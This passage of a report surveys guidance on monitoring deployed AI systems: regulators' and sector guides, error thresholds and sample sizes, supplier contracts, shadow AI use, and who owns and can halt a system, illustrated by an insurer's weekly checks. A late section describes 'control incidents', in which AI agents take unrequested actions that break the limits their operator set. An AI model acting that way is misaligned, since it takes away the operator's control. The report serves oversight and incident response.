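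The guide's annex gives example ranges for about thirty measurements, including an error rate of 0–10%, an average response time of 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, and up to 100 failed logins a day. A single unauthorised change to a file counts as serious. AESIA presents these figures as examples to adapt, and they don't all agree. Accuracy and error rate measure the same thing, but the range for accuracy is 85–100%, so a system that is right 87% of the time has an acceptable accuracy and an unacceptable error rate. The guide's insulin pump normally makes about 45 predictions a minute in one passage, but its expected minimum is 90 in another.

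If the insurer adopted the 10% ceiling unchanged, the number of faulty summaries could rise from 200 a week to nearly 1,000 without triggering an alert. A tolerance makes sense only relative to a baseline and the harm that one error does.

The guide's practical advice is better than its numbers. It recommends keeping a history of test results, because a system that scores 99.8%, then 99.6%, then 99.2% is getting worse even though it remains well above a minimum of 98%. When nobody can immediately know whether a decision was right, such as a decision not to promote an employee, the organisation can have its human resources staff assess some employees in the old way and compare the results. The guide also recommends that alert systems send regular messages when everything is normal, so that supervisors can tell if the alerts have stopped working.

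The guide also advises caution when scores improve but the system has not changed, because the improvement may come from people adapting their inputs to suit the system.

AESIA's short summary of the deployer's duties is less reliable because it makes suspension depend on whether the deployer can contact the provider. Under Article 26, the deployer must suspend use if it suspects a risk, whether or not the provider answers. If the deployer cannot reach the provider about a serious incident, the deployer takes over the provider's duty to report the incident.

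### The United States

NIST's framework lists desirable outcomes under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves organisations to decide how to achieve them. An organisation that follows it monitors how its system behaves in production and has a plan for user feedback, appeals, overrides, incident response, recovery and shutdown. The organisation also sets roles and responsibilities and decides how often to check the system. The framework is general because NIST wrote it for organisations of every size and sector, but this means that two companies can both claim to follow it while one checks its system's outputs weekly and the other annually.

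The last of its five questions is the most useful. To answer it, a company has to decide, before anything goes wrong, who may override the system and how to switch it off. This matters because more than half of ISACA's respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system.

OMB's memorandum binds only federal agencies. For each high-impact use, an agency must carry out testing and periodic human review, where feasible, to find adverse effects on performance and security. The monitoring should be able to detect changes in the system, its data and the context of use. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum safeguards, the agency must stop it, unless its chief AI officer has granted a waiver. The previous administration's memorandum, M-24-10 (2024), required a human review at least once a year and after any significant modification. The current requirement for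 "periodic" review gives agencies more freedom but makes it harder for an inspector to judge whether they comply.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Australian texts

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same method to AI that other ISO standards apply to quality or information security. The organisation must decide what it needs to monitor, how and when to do so, and who will evaluate the results and when. When it finds something that does not meet its own requirements, it must correct the problem and deal with the cause. An outside auditor can then certify that it has done these things.

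A certificate is therefore good evidence that the insurer keeps to its schedule, but much weaker evidence that the schedule works. An insurer that decided to read ten summaries a quarter, and did so, could satisfy the auditor on this point and still miss a doubling of its error rate.

Australia's technical standard goes into more detail about what to watch. *Monitor*, the introduction to the relevant statements, explains that monitoring is needed because changes in inputs or the operating environment can lead to harm. *Statement 38* sets twelve criteria for agencies, several of which other texts neglect. Agencies must examine how well people and the system work together, and the standard suggests interviewing users face to face or observing them as they work, because a survey may reveal less. At the insurer, an hour spent watching a claims handler would show whether they still open the original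 file.

The standard also suggests tracing how people use the system's outputs and looking for groups who are missing from the data. Even a perfect accuracy score would not reveal, for example, that an agency's chatbot receives almost no questions from older people. Agencies must monitor costs, since AI can be much more expensive to run than ordinary software. They must also check that the supplier isn't using their data to improve its own products.

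*Statement 37* covers thresholds and advises agencies to define severity levels, the trigger for each level, whom to alert, and whether to alert them by text message or email. The insurer's Monday procedure would be a reasonable way to follow this advice. But the two statements differ oddly in force. An agency "must" monitor performance and drift against metrics it has defined in advance, but it only "should" define the threshold that triggers an alert. It could therefore meet the mandatory criterion by recording a rising error rate every week without ever triggering an alert.

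The standard's next statement covers processes for resolving incidents.

For companies, the *Guidance for AI adoption* is strongest on responsibility, particularly when the system comes from a supplier. It asks the organisation to document who is accountable for monitoring across the supply chain, from the model's developer to the organisation using it, and to state in the contract what information each side must give the other. The organisation should ask the supplier for its test methods and results and compare them with its own acceptance criteria. A central register records the person accountable for each system. Customers commonly assume that the supplier is checking the system, while the supplier may assume that the customer is, and these measures would help with that problem.

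The guidance also asks each organisation to decide under what conditions it would shut a system down, who would oversee the shutdown, and what staff would use instead. It does not specify which metrics to use or how often "regular" reviews should take place. A firm could complete every item on the list and still have to work out the day-to-day monitoring tasks for itself.

### Guides for hospitals, police forces and banks

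A guide for a single sector can be more specific because its readers use similar systems for similar work. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published one for hospitals in September 2025. It is voluntary and not required for accreditation. It advises hospitals to settle responsibility for monitoring when they buy a system, while they still have some bargaining power over the supplier. It also advises them to monitor a tool more closely if it has more influence on decisions about patients, and to report errors both to their own leaders and to the supplier. The guide encourages hospitals to share safety events confidentially with outside bodies that collect them. It does not specify how many notes a hospital should read or what error rate is too high.

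Helsedirektoratet gives more concrete advice on the checks themselves. For decision support systems, this includes running every new version of a model on a fixed set of test cases, and recording where the model's predictions differ from what later happened to the patient. The insurer could build a fixed test set from 200 old claims for which experienced handlers have agreed on the material facts, and have the model summarise them again after each update. Because the claims stay the same, the likely cause of a clear rise in errors would be the system, not a storm or a new type of customer. The insurer should also run the test at fixed intervals, because suppliers do not announce every change.

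The Norwegian directorate gives the same advice on security. It considers regular testing essential even if nobody has changed the system, because new vulnerabilities may have been discovered. It recommends more extensive monitoring for systems that act with a high degree of autonomy. It does not name a responsible role, specify an interval or give any figures. It makes "the organisation" responsible throughout, which in a large hospital could mean the radiologists, the IT department or a committee.

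The College of Policing gives the most complete outline in the table, in a few short paragraphs. It advises each force to appoint a product manager, who watches for drift and tracks weaknesses found in earlier testing. The force sets thresholds, and a breach triggers human review, retesting, retraining and a fresh referral to its ethics committee. Even without a breach, the force retrains and retests the tool at regular intervals. The College also advises forces to watch for supplier upgrades and to work out in advance which other systems would be affected if they stopped using the AI.

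A force could use this guidance once it had filled in the missing details. For a tool that transcribes interviews, it might have an officer compare thirty transcripts a month with the recordings, and call for a review if two or more contained an error that changed the meaning of an answer. The College provides neither figure, but it makes clear that chief constables are accountable for the technology they authorise, so a force cannot leave these decisions to its supplier.

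Financial institutions have worked with such rules for longer, because a bank can lose a lot of money if it misjudges borrowers using a faulty model. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks*, in force since May 2024, expects a bank to keep an inventory of its models, rank them by risk, have people independent of the developers validate them, and make a named senior manager accountable for all of this. Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, explicitly covers AI and applies to insurers as well as banks. Both expect the institution to monitor performance and escalate poor results, but let it set its own limits.

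Article 26 of the AI Act treats financial institutions as having met its monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in EU financial services law. Rules for financial institutions do not always cover the newest systems, though. The US banking agencies excluded generative AI when they revised their model risk guidance in 2026. That guidance can apply to a model that scores loan applications, but not to a generative model that summarises an applicant's file.

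### The threshold is usually left to the reader

Most of these texts are clear about what to monitor, and several name a responsible role or describe a sensible response. They are less clear about how often to monitor, mostly using only words like "regular" and "periodic". They most often leave the threshold open, either by omitting it or by telling the organisation to choose one. Only AESIA offers a range of figures, as illustrations.

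No single limit on errors could reasonably apply to everyone. An error rate of 2% may be tolerable in summaries that a handler checks against the file, but intolerable in doses from an insulin pump. The texts could still explain how to choose a limit. A percentage is not enough by itself, because its effect depends on how many cases someone checks.

AESIA's annex gives its 10% ceiling for errors without a sample size, so a reader who adopts it cannot tell how often it will raise a false alarm, or how long a real fault could go unnoticed. The insurer's threshold shows why sample size matters. At the baseline error rate of 2%, a threshold of nine faulty summaries in 200, or 4.5%, produces about one false alarm a year. If a smaller insurer used the same 4.5% but had time to check only forty summaries a week, two faulty summaries would be enough to trigger the alarm. At the same 2% error rate,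 this would happen by chance in nearly one week in five, or about ten times a year, and after a few months staff would probably stop taking the alarm seriously.

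## Why detailed guidance has been slow to appear

The threshold in a monitoring guide may be blank because the writer was cautious or because nobody knows what it should be. The NIST study that supplied the six categories of monitoring gives the fullest account of the difficulties. Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 specialists from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one through NIST's AI Consortium with 157 attendees. They also collected 87 papers, starting with a few that NIST specialists suggested and then following up references and attendees' recommendations. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and excerpts from the papers were grouped under the same themes.

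Practitioners' reports of an obstacle, such as cost, show that it exists somewhere, but not how common it is. The organisers invited people to the two smaller workshops because they knew about monitoring, and asked them directly about gaps and barriers. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. At the largest workshop, about 84 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms (they could choose more than one role). A company that had never thought of monitoring its AI would probably not have attended.

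### The right measure depends on the use

The insurer's definition of a material error works only for claims, so a call centre that transcribes phone calls would need a different one. If its tool drops every "um", no harm is done, but if it writes "fifteen" for "fifty", a customer may receive the wrong refund. A guide written for both organisations can only tell them to measure accuracy, and each then has to work out what accuracy means for its own work. One workshop attendee told Rao and colleagues that their organisation could not build simple monitoring tools for all its uses because metrics were calculated differently for each one.

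Guidance has come faster where everyone can use the same measure. NIST has drafted a guide to automated benchmark evaluations, in which software scores a model on a standard set of tasks, and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. Unlike a claim file, a benchmark has the same questions and correct answers in every office.

Even people who set out to write specific guidance have trouble doing so. The monitoring guidelines proposed by Sidhu and colleagues tell organisations to set a target for time to detection (the time between the start of a problem and its discovery) and to define how many false alarms they will tolerate. For example, the guidelines suggest recalibrating thresholds monthly or quarterly, but they do not suggest a threshold.

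This explains why general frameworks are vague better than it explains why guides for a single sector are. An AI scribe does much the same job from one hospital to the next, and hospitals could agree on what counts as a serious error in a visit note. Yet the Joint Commission's guide for American hospitals gives no error rate either, most likely because evidence is lacking.

### Few methods have been tested in real use

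Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources on monitoring, 37 academic and 57 from elsewhere, such as vendors' websites. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation of it, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine reported tests in a live system.

When researchers test a monitor on stored data, they typically check whether it finds faults they already know about. They do not learn how many false alarms it would raise in a year at a busy insurer, or whether staff would still be reading the alarms by the end of that year. Anyone writing guidance needs to know both before recommending an alarm threshold.

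Vendors' figures are a poor substitute for published evaluations. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, reports that over 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product and that customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster. Even if accurate, these figures do not show what share of faults the product misses. The lack of a published evaluation does not show that a tool fails. Of the 45 unevaluated methods, 42 came from outside the academic literature, where companies seldom publish trials.

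Naveed and colleagues also counted how many sources reported each obstacle to monitoring and how many offered at least a partial solution.

| Obstacle | Sources that report it | Sources that address part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibility and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Poor alerts and badly set thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Missing or late ground truth | 15 | 8 |
| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |
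| Telling real drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| No accepted standards | 9 | 2 |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |

Researchers and vendors have worked a lot on drift, which software can calculate from data a company already holds. They have worked much less on unclear responsibility, which a company can settle only by getting several departments to agree. They have given thresholds plenty of attention, but the review still lists how to balance missed faults against false alarms as an open problem. These comparisons are based on counts of publications, which, like the workshops, do not measure how many organisations face each obstacle. Cost may look minor partly because 39 of the sources were the websites of monitoring tools, whose vendors have little reason to emphasise what monitoring costs.

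### Deployers cannot see enough, and products keep changing

The insurer cannot use guidance that requires checking something it has no access to. If the supplier rewrites the model's standing instructions, the insurer can at best notice that its summaries look different. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, more sources (31) reported difficulty finding the cause of a fault than any other obstacle, and for a customer the cause may lie with the supplier. One attendee at the NIST workshops complained that they could not see what outside providers' applications would do with their organisation's data.

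The supplier also lacks information, because it does not know how customers use its model unless they tell it. Records of use may contain personal data that neither side can lawfully pass on without consent. Even the employer cannot see some use, because staff who have an approved AI tool may still use a chatbot through a personal account. This makes it hard to write a guide that divides monitoring between supplier and customer, since its author would need to know what each can see, and that varies by contract.

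AI products also change faster than guidance on them is published. The NIST study is an example. The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to help draft its categories in April 2025, stopped collecting papers in June, and published in March 2026, by which time newer models had replaced all three. Rao and colleagues cite a paper predicting that a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient a year later.

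The pace of change is a weaker reason to avoid writing guidance about procedures than about products. A list of the settings to check in a particular product may well be out of date within months, which is a good reason not to write one. But the insurer's Monday check contains nothing specific to a model, version or feature, so staff could run it unchanged next year with a different supplier.

Agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools) are a harder case. If a supplier's update lets the insurer's system send payments as well as write summaries, a weekly count of faulty summaries no longer covers the main risk. Attendees said it was difficult to ensure, before adopting a supplier's new features, that they could monitor those features and that the features complied with their own policies.

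### Monitoring costs money, and its results can be used against you

The insurer's weekly check takes about 33 hours, which averages twelve seconds a claim across 10,000 claims. A smaller insurer that handled 500 claims a week would need a sample of roughly the same size to notice the same rise in errors, because a sample's reliability depends much more on its size than on the total number of claims. Its check would take four minutes a claim, which might be a large part of the time the summaries save. The smaller company could reasonably decide to monitor less, or to do without the model. A requirement for everyone to check 200 files a week would be far too heavy a burden for small organisations, though easily manageable for large ones, so anyone writing a guide will be tempted to say only that monitoring should be "in proportion to risk".

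The work also needs people who can judge the output. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), based on 16 interviews at 12 companies, found that AI output still had to pass human review, which became harder to scale as output grew. A company can buy more output much faster than it can train an experienced claims handler to review it.

Technical expertise is also scarce, particularly in organisations that pay less. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) reports that such organisations could not match private-sector salaries, and that people without specialist knowledge usually evaluated the tools. One participant said they were struggling to attract qualified AI engineers. These organisations would find a general instruction such as "define suitable metrics" the hardest to follow, and would gain the most from a guide that specifies the metrics.

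Monitoring also creates legal risk. After a month of Monday checks, the insurer has a written record of its own error rate. If a customer sues over an underpaid claim, the customer's lawyer will want to see that record. An insurer that never checked has nothing to hand over. It might still lose the case, and a court might think worse of it for not checking, but a cautious legal department can see the danger of having such records more easily than the danger of lacking them.

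Publishing the results is riskier still, since competitors that publish nothing will look better. Attendees at the NIST workshops cited a lack of incentives to report incidents and noted that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Suppliers face a similar problem because, as one attendee pointed out, customers have to want monitoring features before they will pay for them.

Secrecy of this kind holds back guidance. To recommend a threshold for claims summaries, an author would want to know the error rates at twenty insurers, how often their alarms went off, and how many of those alarms pointed to real errors. The insurers that have such figures have good commercial reasons to keep them private, so the author writes "set an appropriate threshold", and the next insurer has to choose one without data from the others.

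### There is no good model to copy

In many fields, a company that lacks instructions copies a competent peer. For AI monitoring, the obvious companies to copy are those that build the models. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety and security frameworks of 11 AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and noted which monitoring practices each framework stated explicitly, mentioned only in general terms or left out.

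The policies varied widely. Eight of the 11 explicitly offered bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find security flaws. Six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs, while the other five made only vague or high-level commitments to it. About half had a dedicated framework for responding to incidents. Cohere and OpenAI mentioned an incident response plan but gave no operational details. Meta's framework concentrated on assessments before release, and the researchers marked no practice as explicit in it.

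Sidhu and colleagues caution that public documents do not reflect everything these companies do internally. OpenAI, for example, may well have a detailed manual that tells its staff whom to contact out of hours, but other organisations cannot copy it if it is unpublished.

The insurer may also be unable to use much of what developers know, even if they published everything. Many of their safeguards are meant for dangers on a different scale. xAI, for instance, runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on requests about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Microsoft's approach is closer to what the insurer needs, because it requires product teams to have a repeatable process for collecting user feedback and dealing with faults after release. The insurer could adopt the idea but would have to design the process itself.

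Other deployers would be better examples to follow, but few have described what they do. None of the companies in *Agentic AI in Industry* reported production practices at level 4 or 5 of the study's six-level maturity scale, so they had no routines at those levels for others to copy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical studies, also concludes that generative AI practice remains substantially under-studied. It is unclear whether earlier findings about documentation, accountability and missing expertise still apply.

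### Does the guidance already exist under another name?

A sceptic could object that plenty of guidance already exists. Software teams have monitored their systems for decades, security teams have manuals for incidents, and hospitals have procedures for reporting mistakes. On this view, organisations fail to use that guidance because they treat AI as a separate problem and refer it to a committee.

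The objection that useful methods may already exist in other fields is a strong one. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the workshop study, acknowledges that monitoring digital systems for quality is not new, and the study itself mentions that useful methods may sit in research that is "simply framed differently". The workshops were unlikely to uncover such methods, because people asked about gaps in AI monitoring will not usually mention existing quality-control methods. The insurer's Monday check is borrowed from factories, which have long inspected random samples from a batch of parts and stopped the line when too many were faulty.

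Patient safety provides the clearest example of an existing system not being used to track AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs already had a system for reporting medical errors, but its patient safety centre was still waiting for someone to add AI to the menu of causes. More research into monitoring methods would not have made that happen sooner.

Guidance from software operations transfers less well. By 2008, programmers were settling on a set of practices called DevOps, which includes automated checks on software throughout its life. MLOps, a similar set for machine learning, followed. Rao and colleagues estimate that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need. They fall short because conventional monitoring detects slow responses, crashes and error messages, and an AI system can fail without producing any of these, as when a summary gives the wrong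 date of loss.

In April 2025, NIST finalised a new edition of SP 800-61, its general recommendations on responding to cybersecurity incidents (NIST, 2025). In October 2026, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in applying those recommendations to AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. Much of the advice would be familiar to any security team, such as giving the agent access only to what it needs, rehearsing the response to an incident, and building a way to stop the agent quickly. An organisation could start on all of this immediately, even if it doesn't know how fast it could halt its AI system.

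But the agencies also explain why the older guidance is not enough. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in what the agencies call a control incident, the AI system is the source, because it has taken significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. A security team trained to look for intruders may not be watching a tool that the finance department installed on purpose. The agencies' practices are also meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and the agencies say only that these practices "may also apply" to deployers. They leave a system for scoring the severity of incidents to future work. The insurer's faulty summaries would not count as control incidents, since a model that gets a date wrong has not exceeded its instructions.

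NIST's plans suggest the same. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Its bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists future work that includes updating SP 800-61 and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, proposes separate work on incidents in which AI is misused or malfunctions, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety. Guidance on problems such as underpaid insurance claims will probably come later.

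Once someone has found a fault in an AI system, organisations can largely rely on procedures they already have. They know how to name a person to call, stop a system, report a near miss and rehearse an emergency, and many could extend those procedures to AI without waiting for a new standard. Existing methods help less with finding the fault. Organisations have long checked work by sampling it, but a factory inspector can compare each part with a drawing that gives the correct dimensions, and nobody has yet drawn up the equivalent for a claim summary or a visit note.

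### What better guidance could change

Guidance would help most with the details of what to check, and writing it would require no new technology or law. A trade association could define a material error in a claim summary, give examples of mistakes that count, and explain how large and small insurers can choose a sample and a threshold. This would spare hundreds of companies the same work, and organisations without specialists would benefit most. The guide could also refer readers to the security and safety procedures they already have.

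Untested methods are a different problem, because an author cannot supply the missing evidence alone. Somebody has to fund trials in working organisations, and those organisations have to let researchers see their errors. Until then, a provisional threshold would be more useful than none, if the guide explains the reasoning and tells readers to revise the figure as their own results come in.

Guidance can save each organisation the work of designing its own checks, but someone still has to read the files. Even with better guidance, if the small insurer has nobody to spare for 33 hours a week, it has to find the money for more staff time, accept slower detection or use the model for fewer tasks.

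How much information an organisation can get from its AI supplier depends on its bargaining power. A guide can provide a contract clause that requires the supplier to give notice of every change to the model. A national health service might get a supplier to sign it, but a dental practice with four staff will be offered the standard terms. Only a legal duty on the supplier is likely to make much difference for customers of that size.

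An organisation that voluntarily publishes its error rate takes a risk that its competitors avoid, and no guide can change that. Requiring all of them to report would remove the disadvantage of going first, and legal protection for confidential reports would reduce the danger from lawsuits. Either would also give guide writers the figures they now lack. But if reporting became mandatory before there was agreement on what to count, it would mostly produce figures that cannot be compared. One insurer might report every misspelt name, and another only the errors that cost a customer money.

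## Deciding which systems to monitor and who is responsible

An organisation can begin without waiting for better guidance, because its first task is to find out which AI systems it uses. The insurer's managers know about the claims summaries because they signed the contract, but they may not know that their email software has been updated and now drafts replies to customers, or that a handler pastes medical reports into a chatbot through a personal account.

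### Listing the systems in use

Purchase records show only what someone knowingly bought as AI. To find AI features added in an update, the insurer has to ask its suppliers. The MindForge handbook, written by a group of banks, insurers and technology companies led by Singapore's central bank, recommends asking each supplier whether a product contains or connects to AI, particularly when a contract comes up for renewal. The insurer has to keep asking because, according to Fintech News Singapore's coverage of the handbook, many contracts don't require a supplier to tell customers when it adds an AI component.

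Personal accounts are harder to find. The security company Netskope found that 47% of employees who used generative AI did so through personal accounts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations, in which up to a third used AI without their IT department's oversight. The figures are not directly comparable, and both companies sell to IT departments, but the practice is clearly common. Expense claims won't reveal much of it, because 39% of employees surveyed by the market researcher IDC (2025) in Europe, the Middle East and Africa used free AI tools at work and another 17% paid for their own.

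A ban is unlikely to solve this. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a survey of more than 1,000 American employees in which 59% used unapproved AI tools. Among executives and senior managers the figure was 93%, which means many of the people enforcing a ban would be breaking it. The article suggests that staff use unapproved tools because the approved ones often don't meet their needs. The insurer will probably learn more if it promises not to punish anyone for what they disclose, asks about tasks ("what did you last use a chatbot for?"), and then provides an approved tool for the tasks that keep coming up.

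The list can be a spreadsheet. *Guidance for AI adoption* recommends recording details such as each system's purpose, accountable person, limitations, updates, test results and review dates. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment questionnaire, asks whether the organisation has a process for adding new systems, whether it reviews the list at least twice a year, and what proportion of its systems are on the list. An organisation can answer the last question only for the systems it knows about. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Canada's rules for financial institutions also require them to track recently withdrawn models. That makes sense for the insurer, because a customer may complain in June about a claim that a handler decided in March with the help of a system the insurer has since dropped.

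In its response to Singapore's draft guidelines, ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, objected to duplicate processes for AI, especially where the AI is part of another service. This is a good argument against assessing every email feature at length, but a weak one against listing them. It takes a minute to write down that the email software drafts replies, and nobody can judge the feature harmless without knowing it exists.

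### Ranking them by what could go wrong

The insurer cannot sample every system's output every Monday. It can decide which systems to prioritise by asking how badly an error could hurt someone, how many people it would affect, whether the insurer could put it right afterwards, and whether the system can act before a person approves.

A tool that writes minutes of internal meetings ranks low on all four. A faulty claim summary can cost a customer hundreds of pounds, the model writes 10,000 summaries a week, and the insurer can repay an underpaid customer only if someone discovers the mistake. A handler still makes the decision, though. If the insurer bought an agent that paid small claims by itself, each mistake might cost less, but nobody could catch it before the money left. Some errors cannot be reversed, such as when an employer wrongly rejects an applicant and then fills the job.

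The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) turns such judgements into numbers. A team scores the likelihood and the impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A likelihood below 5% scores 1, and one above 80% scores 5. A cost to the service user below £1,000 scores 1 for impact, and one above £100,000 scores 5.

The risk score depends heavily on whether the team counts the loss per customer or across all customers. Suppose one in ten of the insurer's 200 faulty summaries a week leads to a £400 underpayment. Some customer is almost certain to lose money, so the likelihood is 5. If the team counts the loss per customer, the impact is 1 and the risk scores 5 out of 25. If it counts the loss across all customers for a year, the total is £416,000, the impact is 5 and the risk scores 25. Multiplying likelihood by impact also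 gives a near-certain nuisance the same score as a catastrophe with a 4% chance of happening.

A simpler rule avoids both problems. The insurer ranks a use high if one error could do serious harm or if small errors add up to a large loss across everyone affected. It then moves the use up a step if the harm is hard to reverse or the system acts without approval.

CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a model for UK public bodies that CDDO still describes as work in progress, sets out four tiers. All four require a named owner, a monitoring plan and a tested way to switch the AI off. R1, the lowest, adds light checks such as basic testing, usage logs and a brief look at privacy and security. R4, the highest, covers decisions with legal or safety consequences and requires independent assurance and fresh certification every quarter. "Low-stakes summarisation" belongs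 in R1, while decisions about eligibility belong in R3. A manager classifying the insurer's model would choose R3 if they considered that a customer is then paid or refused, but might choose R1 if they considered only that the model summarises.

### An owner, a reviewer and someone who can stop the system

Each system above the lowest level needs an owner, who makes sure monitoring happens, and a reviewer, who checks the owner's work. It also needs a named person with the authority to halt it. Official texts are often vague about these roles. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) notes that many frameworks leave out roles altogether. It lists 19 functions that might be involved, from finance to physical security, but is hesitant to prescribe who should own what, because organisations differ so much.

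*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, distinguishes a model's owner, who coordinates monitoring, from its reviewer, who may assess the monitoring results, and its approver, who permits its use. The reviewer should not depend on the system. If the Monday sample contains nine faulty summaries, a head of claims with a backlog to clear may be tempted to decide that the ninth error was not material. InfoGovANZ's *AI Testing Plan (Template)* (2025) assigns independent challenge to risk and compliance staff, and adds internal audit for systems with elevated risk.

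OSFI notes that the approver is often a committee. A committee is suitable for deciding whether to adopt a model, but not for stopping one urgently outside working hours. CDDO requires a named person who can pause, disable or roll back the AI. That person needs a deputy and a written assurance that they will not be blamed for stopping the AI in good faith.

It should usually be easier to stop a system than to restart it. At the insurer, an unnecessary halt delays some claims, while failing to halt the system when needed lets faulty summaries reach handlers for another week. But before a hospital switches off a tool that warns of deteriorating patients, the person halting it must have nurses start making the observations by hand.

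### What to agree with the supplier

The insurer can do much of this alone, but some information can only come from its supplier. The insurer should ask the supplier for five things before signing the contract.

| What to ask for | What it allows the insurer to do | What to do if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes, ideally 30 days ahead | Test the new version on old claims before staff rely on it | Choose a dated version if the product offers one, and repeat the test monthly |
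| Access to logs | Find out which version wrote a faulty summary | Save each request and summary, with the time, in its own systems |
| A fault-reporting channel with a deadline for replies | Get a recurring error to someone who can fix it | Use ordinary customer support and keep a copy of every report |
| Notice of incidents at other customers | Recheck its own summaries before its customers complain | Follow user groups and public incident databases |
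| The ability to return to an earlier version | Keep working while the supplier repairs the new one | Keep a manual process or a second supplier ready |

If the first item refers only to "material changes", the supplier can decide what is material. Fintech News Singapore suggests naming new AI features, significant retraining and changes to data handling. The insurer should also name changes to the model's standing instructions and filters.

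CDDO sets out what should follow a notice. In the lowest tier, someone informs the owner. In R2, the team repeats its tests, and in R3 it also pauses the service until the tests are finished. In R4, the service stops until a senior official approves it. These pauses could become expensive if a supplier changes its model every month. To avoid them, the insurer can ask the supplier to keep both versions available for a few weeks, and test the new one while staff continue to use the old one.

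*Guidance for AI adoption* recommends that customers in turn tell suppliers about faults and unexpected bias, as far as privacy and commercial secrecy allow. A supplier is more likely to find out why its system gets dates wrong if forty customers report the problem than if none do.

### When the supplier refuses

Fintech News Singapore expects most suppliers to accept a notice clause on request. Large banks may be able to get one, but small customers often won't, and they remain responsible for the AI systems they use. For example, CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that Singapore's new guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate for them.

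The MindForge handbook discusses substitutes for information that a supplier withholds. One is an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. The handbook's example covers breaches of intellectual property, so the insurer would have to check whether the indemnity also covers underpaid claims. Even a broad indemnity pays out only after the harm has happened. Another substitute is an outside auditor's report. A small firm can't afford to commission one, but it can ask for any report the supplier already has. These reports can be incomplete. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) rated one AI system very highly on most of the available tests, but could not test the integrity of its data because it had no access to the data sets behind a third party's model.

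The remaining substitute is the customer's own testing, which is usually the best option for small customers because it needs no one else's cooperation. A dental practice that uses AI to draft letters to patients can keep twenty old cases with approved letters and run the cases through the tool again each month. A set this small won't reveal a slight decline, but it should show if the tool has started leaving out allergies altogether.

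The handbook also contains a standard form, the AI Card, on which a supplier describes its model, the model's intended uses and limitations, and how customers can monitor it. Sending the form costs nothing, and a supplier that receives it from many small customers has a reason to write one good answer. Fintech News Singapore recommends a one-page policy on incomplete answers that specifies which substitutes the organisation will accept and who can approve the purchase. Without such a policy, whoever wants the product most tends to make the decision. If the use ranks high and neither the supplier's answers nor the customer's own tests are good enough, the customer should limit the product to less risky work or buy another.

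### A central team, the department, or both

A central team can apply the same standards everywhere, hire specialists and notice when two departments have trouble with the same supplier. But it does not know each department's work, so an AI specialist at head office may see nothing wrong with a summary that gives the date a customer reported a leak as the date the leak began. A claims handler would spot the mistake at once. A central team can also delay approvals, and staff who wait three months for one may use personal AI accounts instead.

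If each department monitors its own systems, the people checking know what a mistake looks like. But they also have targets that the system helps them meet, and they may lack the skills to choose a sample or a threshold. Standards also come to differ between departments. CDDO found that some government teams over-engineered their controls while others had too few. It says the most common failure is not using AI at all, because nobody was sure what was good enough.

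Under CDDO's mixed approach, a central board sets the risk tiers, a board in each department decides whether a service goes live, and the team that runs the service monitors it and handles incidents. Teams can adopt pre-approved kinds of low-risk tool without going to a board. The weakness of a mixed approach is that the service team and the board can each assume the other is reading the results. For example, the team sends the board its monthly figures and takes the lack of a reply as approval, while the board assumes the team would have raised any problem.

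The insurer would probably do best with a mixture of people from inside and outside claims, because claims staff have the knowledge to judge the summaries but can't do so impartially. It doesn't need a new body for this. Singapore's central bank proposed dedicated oversight across departments for firms with material AI risks, according to Mondaq, whereas ASIFMA wanted new structures only where absolutely necessary. A firm with one or two high-ranking uses can give the job to its existing risk committee, as long as someone on the committee has to read the results and reply.

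Even large firms need time to set this up. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions have until October 2027 to meet the first part of the new guidelines and until October 2028 to meet the rest. According to Digital Policy Alert, the first part covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over each AI system's life cycle.

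### How these arrangements fail

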